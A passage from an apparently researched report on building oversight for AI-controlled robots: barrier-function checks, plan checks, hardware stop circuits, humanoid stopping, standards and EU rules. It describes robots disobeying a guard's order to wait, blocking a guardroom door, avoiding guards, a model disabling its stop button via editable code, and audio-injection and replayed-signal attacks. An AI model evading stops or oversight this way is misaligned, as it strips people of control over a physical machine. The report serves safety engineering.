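while adjusting λ. If the average cost is above d, training raises λ and harm becomes more expensive. If it is below d, λ falls. The designer therefore chooses a limit and doesn't have to guess how many points a collision should subtract.

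Say each collision counts as 1 and the limit d is 0.01, which allows an average of one collision per 100 runs. A motor model can meet this limit and still hit something every time it enters one unusual corridor, as long as that corridor appears in fewer than one training run in 100. The designer therefore also has to check the results scene by scene.

A check outside the motor model applies to every movement and is easier to change than the model's training. If the building's owner lowers the speed limit, an engineer can update the check the same day, while the model might need more training. But a check can only correct what it can measure, and a robot that constantly reaches the check's limits will move badly, so it makes sense to use both the check and training. Neither changes a decision the reasoning model has already made, so a robot can avoid collisions and still go to the wrong place.

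### Control barrier functions

For distance and speed, engineers can use a check with a mathematical guarantee. A control barrier function, h, is a number that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The check keeps h at or above zero by requiring

dh/dt ≥ −a · h,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and a is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all.

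Suppose the patrol robot must stay at least 0.5 m from people. If D is the distance to the nearest person, then h = D − 0.5. Approaching a stationary person at speed v makes h fall by v metres per second, so the requirement becomes

v ≤ a · (D − 0.5).

With a = 1 per second, the robot may approach at 1 m/s from 1.5 m away, but only at 0.2 m/s from 0.7 m. At 0.5 m it has to stop. If it always moves at the highest permitted speed, the remaining margin shrinks as

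h(t) = h(0) · e^(−at).

The robot starts 1.5 m away, is 0.87 m away after one second and 0.55 m after three, and never crosses the limit.

This requirement doesn't have to be built into the motor model. The model proposes a velocity u, and a small program sends the wheels the closest velocity that satisfies the requirement. At 0.7 m, the program reduces a proposed approach speed of 0.6 m/s to 0.2 m/s but leaves one of 0.1 m/s unchanged. The robot can back away as fast as its other limits allow.

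The guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. If the person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, a robot 0.7 m away has to retreat at 0.8 m/s, and with a wall behind it there may be no command that satisfies the requirement. The robot must also be able to brake hard enough. Following the curve above from 1 m/s takes a deceleration of 1 m/s². Setting a to 4 would let the robot keep its speed for longer, but it would then have to brake at 4 m/s², which a heavy robot may not manage without tipping over.

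The program also needs the person's location. *Towards Agentic Robots* describes CORE, which marks unsafe regions from camera images and filters the controller's commands. If the vision software fails to detect the cleaner, the filter will not keep the robot away from them. Hansen and Xu found that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when someone was nearby, but Google DeepMind warned that the equivalent feature in an earlier version "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A designer should treat this feature as an extra layer and use dedicated sensors for safety-critical limits.

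### Actions that pass every check

Suppose a guard tells the patrol robot to wait on the third floor with 15 per cent charge left, and the reasoning model calls `navigate_to("charger")`. The written rules forbid hurting people, and the trip won't hurt anyone. The second model detects an empty corridor. No logical condition mentions charging, and the barrier function keeps the robot half a metre from anyone it meets. Every layer approves the trip, so the robot travels safely but disobeys the guard.

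The same thing can happen if the robot parks across the guardroom doorway. It can do this at walking pace without touching anyone, but the guard then can't get out to press the button on its back. The action is harmful because it reduces people's control over the robot, which checking the movement alone won't reveal.

Existing benchmarks have much the same gap. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* finds that tests for embodied agents concentrate on physical hazards, mostly in simulated households. ASIMOV-Agentic covers more, including operating limits, but in the stops Google DeepMind describes, the model itself triggers the stop because of a fault or a person nearby. A model could handle those cases well and still ignore an order that interrupts its own plan.

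A badly designed check can even cause the evasion. An engineer might write a barrier function for the battery, with h equal to the remaining charge minus the charge needed to get home. As h approached zero, the filter would override the reasoning model's "wait" action and send the robot to its charger. Any rule that protects the robot therefore has to rank below an order to stop.

Restarting needs similar care. In Hansen and Xu's test, ER 2 resumed work on its own once the area was clear. That is the right behavior when a person has only walked past. But if the software records a guard's order to wait as the same kind of pause, the robot will resume work once the guard steps away.

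For a direct order, the repair is easy. When an authorised person says "wait", software outside the reasoning model sets a flag, and a rule blocks every movement call until an authorised person clears it:

`if hold_active and call.moves_robot: block(call)`

This check works like one of RoboSafe's prerequisites, in that the guard must release the robot before it can leave. It doesn't require knowing why the robot is trying to leave. It must reliably recognise the order and the person giving it, and it needs an exception for moving out of someone's way that is narrow enough that the robot can't use it to go downstairs.

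### Checking whole plans

The flag doesn't help if the robot avoids receiving the order, for instance by patrolling whichever floor the guards aren't on. Each trip is permitted on its own, so a check has to consider several actions together.

*EMBGuard* (2026) explains how the household benchmark IS-Bench does this for physical dangers. Some of the benchmark's conditions must hold immediately before an action. For example, if an electric blender is lying in the sink, the robot has to move it before wiping the sink. Other conditions apply only at the end of the task. EMBGuard uses the first kind.

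A designer could write both kinds of condition for the patrol robot. Before every step, a guard must be able to reach the stop button, and the robot must not have stood in a doorway for more than ten seconds. By the end of the plan, the robot must have returned any door code it borrowed. These conditions don't mention motives, so the checker only has to work out where the robot will be and what access it will have. The doorway rule would catch the robot outside the guardroom whether it was evading the guard or had chosen a bad place to wait.

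Avoiding guards is harder to prohibit with a rule because a robot doing its job will often be away from them anyway. One option is to run the planner twice on the same night's work, with the guards on different floors, and compare the routes. If the robot always moves away from the guards, someone should investigate why. The designer can also check the logs. Suppose the guards are always together on one of four floors, and a robot that ignored them would be on their floor a quarter of the time. In 40 independent checks, that robot should be on their floor about ten times. It would be there two times or fewer in only about one in 1,000 such sets of checks.

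That result would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove evasion. The owner may have told the robot not to disturb people, or the guards may spend the night on a floor with few doors. Checks from the same night also aren't independent, so spreading them over many nights is better.

A plan check has to run again whenever the plan changes, because a robot can replace an approved route as soon as it meets a blocked corridor. The check also can't examine intentions that the model never writes down, so the only checks left for an end-to-end model are comparing routes and reviewing the logs.

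### What false refusals cost

Each extra check increases the chance of blocking a harmless action. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, counts a refusal as excessive if the action was legitimate and neither the rules nor the situation gave a valid reason to refuse it. The same definition suits a robot's checks because it separates mistaken blocks from justified blocks that annoyed someone.

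RoboSafe reduced the completion of safe tasks by about 7 percentage points, and ThinkSafe reduced it by 72. If those rates applied to a nightly patrol of 40 doors, with each door as one task, the robot would miss about three more doors a night with RoboSafe and 29 more with ThinkSafe. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports that prompting agents to reason about safety on IS-Bench also made them less likely to finish their tasks, though it made them safer.

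False refusals are also a safety problem, because people stop paying attention to them. Say the patrol robot proposes 2,000 actions a night, of which two are dangerous. A check that catches both and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest will block about 22 actions, 20 of them harmless. A guard who has to review all 22 will probably soon approve them without looking.

Blocking an action can also be unsafe. RoboSafe's arm stopped with the knife still in its grip, which was safer than swinging it but still a hazard. A robot that stops halfway through a fire door keeps the door open. For each kind of action, the designer has to decide what the robot does after a block, such as lowering the arm or reversing out of the doorway.

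The reasoning model will usually try something else after a block. Safety Chip, another check in *Towards Agentic Robots*, encourages this by prompting the planner again after it breaks a rule. That helps a robot find a safe route, but it also gives the robot more chances to find an action the check misses. If a check misses 5 per cent of dangerous proposals, and the model makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

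1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent.

After two or three blocks for the same purpose, the robot should stop trying and call a guard.

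## Building a stop function the agent cannot disable

People need to be able to halt the robot whatever its models are doing. The language model in Palisade Research's robot-dog test could disable the stop button, because the button worked through code that the model could edit. A stop function should have nothing the agent can edit between the button and the motors.

### From the button to the motors

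An independent stop on the patrol robot could work like this. Pressing the red button opens two electrical contacts. A safety controller, a small computer that runs only fixed safety software, detects that the current through them has stopped. It then opens two relays to cut the motors' power, and springs push the brakes onto the wheels. A guard can also trigger the stop with a handheld transmitter, which reaches the same controller through a separate radio receiver. Neither signal passes through the computer that runs the reasoning model and the motor model.

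The robot can move only while current flows through the stop circuit, so a broken wire stops it just as pressing the button does. A robot with a loose wire behind its button therefore can't keep patrolling, even if its objective gives it no reason to report the fault. If the first relay sticks, the second still cuts the power.

The agent must not be able to

- change the safety controller's program, speed limits or time limits
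- power the motors by another route
- block the radio receiver or imitate the guard's transmitter
- delay a stop by finishing an action or asking for confirmation
- restart the robot, or erase the record of the stop.

The safety controller can report a stop to the robot's main computer but should accept no settings from it. Engineers can update the controller through a port that needs a physical key, but somebody then has to visit every robot for every update.

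Keeping the models out of the path also saves time. A robot moving at speed v, with a delay t before it brakes at a deceleration b, travels

d = v · t + v²/(2b)

before it stops. At 1 m/s, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², that is 0.35 m. If the stop had to wait 2 seconds for a reasoning model, it would be 2.25 m. Real machines may need more room than the first figure. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, the manual for a four-legged robot with its button on the rear, tells users to assume up to about 1 m on flat ground and possibly more on slopes.

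### Three kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories.

| Category | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power immediately | Anything the motors were holding up may fall |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then loses power | The stop depends on the control system until the power goes off |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and keeps its power | A fault could set it moving again |

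A Category 0 stop suits a robot that stands safely without power. MiR's *Safety functions overview* describes a wheeled robot whose emergency button cuts the power and applies spring-loaded brakes. The patrol robot can use the same method for its red button. If it later gets an arm, the arm's joints will need brakes too, or the arm will drop when the power is cut.

Category 2 is more convenient when a guard orders the robot to wait, because the robot can move again as soon as the guard releases it. While the robot waits, the safety controller should monitor the wheels and cut the power if they turn.

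### Stopping a humanoid that is carrying a box

Suppose a 60 kg humanoid is walking at 1 m/s with a 10 kg box, and somebody presses a button that cuts its power. Its joints go limp and it falls. If its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases

60 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 470 joules,

without counting the box. Its forward motion carried only 30 joules, so the stop has released about 16 times the energy it was meant to remove. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that such a fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that made somebody press the button.

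The humanoid can't simply freeze either. A simple model treats it as a weight on top of a stick. To come to rest, it has to put a foot ahead of its centre of mass by

v · √(h/g),

where h is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With h at 0.9 m, this is 30 cm at 1 m/s, so the robot needs at least one more step. At 0.3 m/s it is 9 cm, and the foot already on the floor may reach that far. Holding the box 40 cm in front of the body moves the combined centre of mass forward by about 6 cm, so a stop that works with empty hands may fail with a load.

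*Emergent stop for humanoid robots* (Tanaka, Takubo and colleagues, 2006) describes a method that changes a robot's gait in real time when it receives a stop command. The size of the change depends on when in the stride the command arrives. The method adjusts the planned path of the zero moment point, roughly the point on the floor where the ground's push balances the robot's motion. If that point stays under the feet, the robot doesn't tip over.

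*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, deals with situations in which a robot can't be stopped safely. When somebody presses the stop button, a fixed fallback controller tries to bring the robot to a stable posture. It may fail if, for example, the robot is in the middle of a long stride with a heavy load. Sun, Pan and colleagues call the states from which the controller reliably succeeds the safe-stoppable envelope, and train a neural network to predict whether the robot is still inside it. A designer could have the robot slow down whenever it nears the edge of the envelope. This would limit how fast it walks and how much it carries, and the network could still be wrong about a floor or load unlike those in its training.

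A humanoid's stop therefore can't be as independent as a wheeled robot's, because the software that keeps the humanoid upright has to carry out the stop. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a factory cell where an external safety system tells a humanoid to halt and remain standing. A watchdog timer also halts the robot if messages stop arriving. The researchers only tentatively compare this halt to a Category 1 stop, because they haven't verified how the robot stops internally or whether it ever loses power. Existing standards apply directly to the parts that detect the danger and command the stop, but only partly to the robot's reaction.

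The balance software should at least run on a computer that the reasoning model can't write to. A designer can add a hardware timer that cuts the power five seconds after the button press, whatever the software has done. This limits how long a faulty or tampered-with controller can keep the robot moving, though at 1 m/s it could still walk 5 m in that time. A humanoid halfway down a staircase might fall when the timer runs out, so the designer may have to keep it off stairs. Its hands should grip by spring force, so that it doesn't drop a load on someone when the power is cut.

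### Where the standards stand

Manufacturers can't yet certify a humanoid's stop function against a dedicated standard. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025 and is based on the assumption that a robot is safe once its power is off. BSI, the British standards body, notes in the case for a new standard that ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around. The standard for driverless trucks, ISO 3691-4, excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover robots in industrial settings.

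The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. ISO lists it as a committee draft under consultation, so it has more stages to pass before publication. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European version that began in January. A second part will cover installing these robots in a workplace. The IEEE Humanoid Study Group's *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025) describes the risks particular to humanoids and sets out a route to standards for them.

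The draft covers only workplaces that bar or restrict public access. An office building at night might qualify, but a shop during opening hours wouldn't. The wheeled patrol robot doesn't need to balance, so it would come under a different ISO project, for industrial mobile robots, which was still a working draft.

Until these standards are ready, a buyer should ask for the manufacturer's stop test results, including the speeds, loads and floors used, because a robot that stops reliably with empty hands may not do so when carrying boxes down a ramp.

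### When the robot is out of reach

Even a stop button that works perfectly is useless if nobody can reach it. A robot can drive away from a guard, park with its button against a wall, enter a locked room or stop reporting its position. The same measures help whether it does these things deliberately or by accident.

| Measure | What it makes harder | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons on opposite sides of the robot and on each floor | Blocking access to a single button | More accidental presses and more parts to test |
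| Handheld radio stop | Moving out of reach | Flat batteries, dead spots and forged signals |
| Loss-of-signal stop | Blocking the radio or leaving its range | Unnecessary stops in lifts and basements |
| Low speed limit | Outpacing a guard | Longer patrols |
| Doors and lifts that the robot can't open alone | Entering places where people can't follow | Unchecked rooms, or a guard who has to open doors |
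| Position tracking by the building's own sensors | Failing to report | Installation, and less privacy for the staff |

The robot's speed affects how quickly a person can catch it. A guard who walks at 1.5 m/s needs 40 seconds to catch a robot that is 20 m ahead and moving away at 1 m/s. If the safety controller limits the robot to 0.5 m/s, the guard needs 20 seconds, but the patrol takes about twice as long.

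An ordinary radio stop fails if the robot doesn't receive the signal. With a loss-of-signal stop, the guardroom instead sends a "permission to move" message ten times a second, and the safety controller stops the robot if none arrives for half a second. An agent that blocks its own radio therefore brings itself to a halt. The robot's main computer must not hold the key that produces these messages, or it could send them to itself.

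The number of unnecessary stops depends on the building's radio coverage. If interference destroys 10 per cent of the messages at random, the chance of losing any given five consecutive messages is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. An eight-hour shift has 288,000 messages, so the robot would stop unnecessarily about three times a night. Waiting for ten missing messages would almost eliminate these stops, but at 1 m/s the robot would travel another half metre before braking. With either setting, the robot would still stop in a lift that blocks the signal completely, so the owner would have to put a transmitter inside the lift or keep the robot on one floor.

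Stopping the robot's body may also leave the agent running. If the reasoning model is in the cloud, it can still send messages, unlock doors or ask a second robot to finish the patrol. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) raises this problem for AI agents generally, since control over them is divided among many actors and a stop at one point may not reach the others. The patrol robot's stop should therefore also suspend the agent's access to doors, accounts and other machines. The agent then can't call for help, so the safety controller needs its own link to the guardroom.

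### Who may stop the robot and who may restart it

Perez begins with the example of an escalator, which has a stop button that anyone may press. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. The stop button worked, but people passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Someone can also press such a button without a reason, and the sudden stop can injure people.

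Anyone should be able to press the patrol robot's physical stop button. A cleaner whose hand is trapped can't fetch a guard or enter a password. A burglar can press the button too, but the safety controller can alert the guardroom at the same time so that a guard comes.

Spoken commands are much less reliable if they go through the reasoning model. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, gave four models pictures of household scenes and transcripts of what a robot had heard. Some transcripts contained a short false warning, which an attacker could play through a hidden speaker. Over several turns of conversation, these warnings halted the robot in up to 98.3 per cent of trials. Two different warnings worked better than the same one repeated, apparently because the models treated them as independent evidence.

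Instructions to distrust the audio reduced the attacks' effect on some models, but also made them less responsive to real hazards. Some models no longer halted and just kept acknowledging the warnings. Single warnings often failed too, which is just as worrying for someone in real danger. Averaged over all the models and instructions, including those to distrust audio, the word "stop" halted the robot in only 10.4 per cent of trials, and "robot must stop immediately" in 33.9 per cent. All four models are now well behind the best, and the tests covered only their decisions, with no physical robot. Even so, the patrol robot needs a separate speech detector that can trigger a pause without going through the reasoning model. A television will sometimes set it off, but unnecessary pauses are tolerable on a patrol.

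Remote commands need stricter control because an attacker can send them without being present. Slashdot's *Hacker Finds Kill Switch for Submachine Gun Wielding Robot Dog* describes how a hacker used a copied radio signal to shut down a Unitree robot dog, which fell to the ground. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* covers a more serious flaw that let outsiders take control of the machines. A remote stop should carry a code that changes every time, so replaying an old signal does nothing. The safety controller should check the code rather than the agent, since some of Biyani and colleagues' models kept working after verifying a signed stop request.

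Restarting deserves the strictest control of all, because a mistaken restart can injure the person who pressed the button.

| Command | Who may give it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Physical stop | Anyone | None |
| Remote stop | Guards and the owner | Authenticated transmitter |
| Restart after a stop | A guard standing beside the robot | Key, and a look at what caused the stop |
| Change to the stop settings | A named engineer | Physical key and a permanent record |

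To restart MiR's robot after an emergency stop, someone has to release every emergency button and then press a separate restart button. This way, releasing one button can't accidentally set the robot moving.

### What EU law requires

The European Union (2026) sets its main rules on stopping in the Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once somebody has given a stop command. The manufacturer must protect safety-critical software against accidental or intentional corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software. A stop function that depends on code the agent can edit would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

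The general rules on emergency stops require a device that works at all times and doesn't restart the machine when released. These rules don't apply to travel, which has its own section. A self-propelled machine must be able to slow down and stop safely at every permitted speed, load and slope. Where safety requires it, the machine must also have an emergency device with fully independent controls in case the main device fails. Remote-controlled machines must stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a set time.

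Autonomous mobile machines must also have a supervisory function where relevant. It lets a person remotely receive alerts and stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, provided the person can see the area directly or indirectly. The machine must not be able to operate unless this function is active. A patrol robot would therefore have to stop moving if it stopped reporting to its supervisor.

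*Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) identifies the regulation's separate treatment of machines with "self-evolving behaviour" as one of its novel features. Such a machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. No machine may change its settings or rules, even while learning, if the change could create a hazard. A nightly review could therefore rewrite the robot's notes on which doors stick, but not its speed limit near people. It is less clear whether the law would stop the robot from learning to leave an empty corridor after a guard says "wait", because this disobedience poses no obvious physical danger.

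If machine learning with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, an outside body has to assess it before sale. This could apply to a learned stop monitor like Sun, Pan and colleagues'. But the regulation's safety annex doesn't define "self-evolving", so a manufacturer that freezes its network before sale might argue that the term doesn't cover it.

The AI Act separately requires human oversight. As Perez explains, Article 14 requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires users to suspend the system when they have reason to think it presents a risk. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took machinery out of the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules in July 2026. The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery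 Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The provisions it must reflect include Article 14 but not Article 26, so the duty to suspend a risky robot may not carry over.

A patrol robot could still come directly under the AI Act because of how its owner uses it. If it identifies strangers by their faces, for example, the rules for high-risk uses would probably apply from 2 December 2027. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the whole Act is expected to be in effect in 2028.

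Trade union officials Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, is less critical and describes the change as meant to move the obligations, not remove them, although their effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The delay matters more for the wider duties of human oversight than for stopping, where the gap looks fairly small because the Machinery Regulation's own rules apply from January 2027.

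Perez argues that lawmakers rely too much on the image of a kill switch. A law on stopping should also settle who may order a stop, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts. Of the forty AI governance instruments Perez surveyed, only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume.

Perez's data suggest that for robots, the stop hardware still comes first. Two language models classified about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 that Perez kept for analysis, nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, cases of physical harm mostly lacked the technical means to stop, while cases of fraud or biased scoring usually lacked the legal authority. The patrol robot's owner needs a working stop button before a written procedure, but the guards should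 also know that they may press it without asking, and who decides when the robot can return to service.
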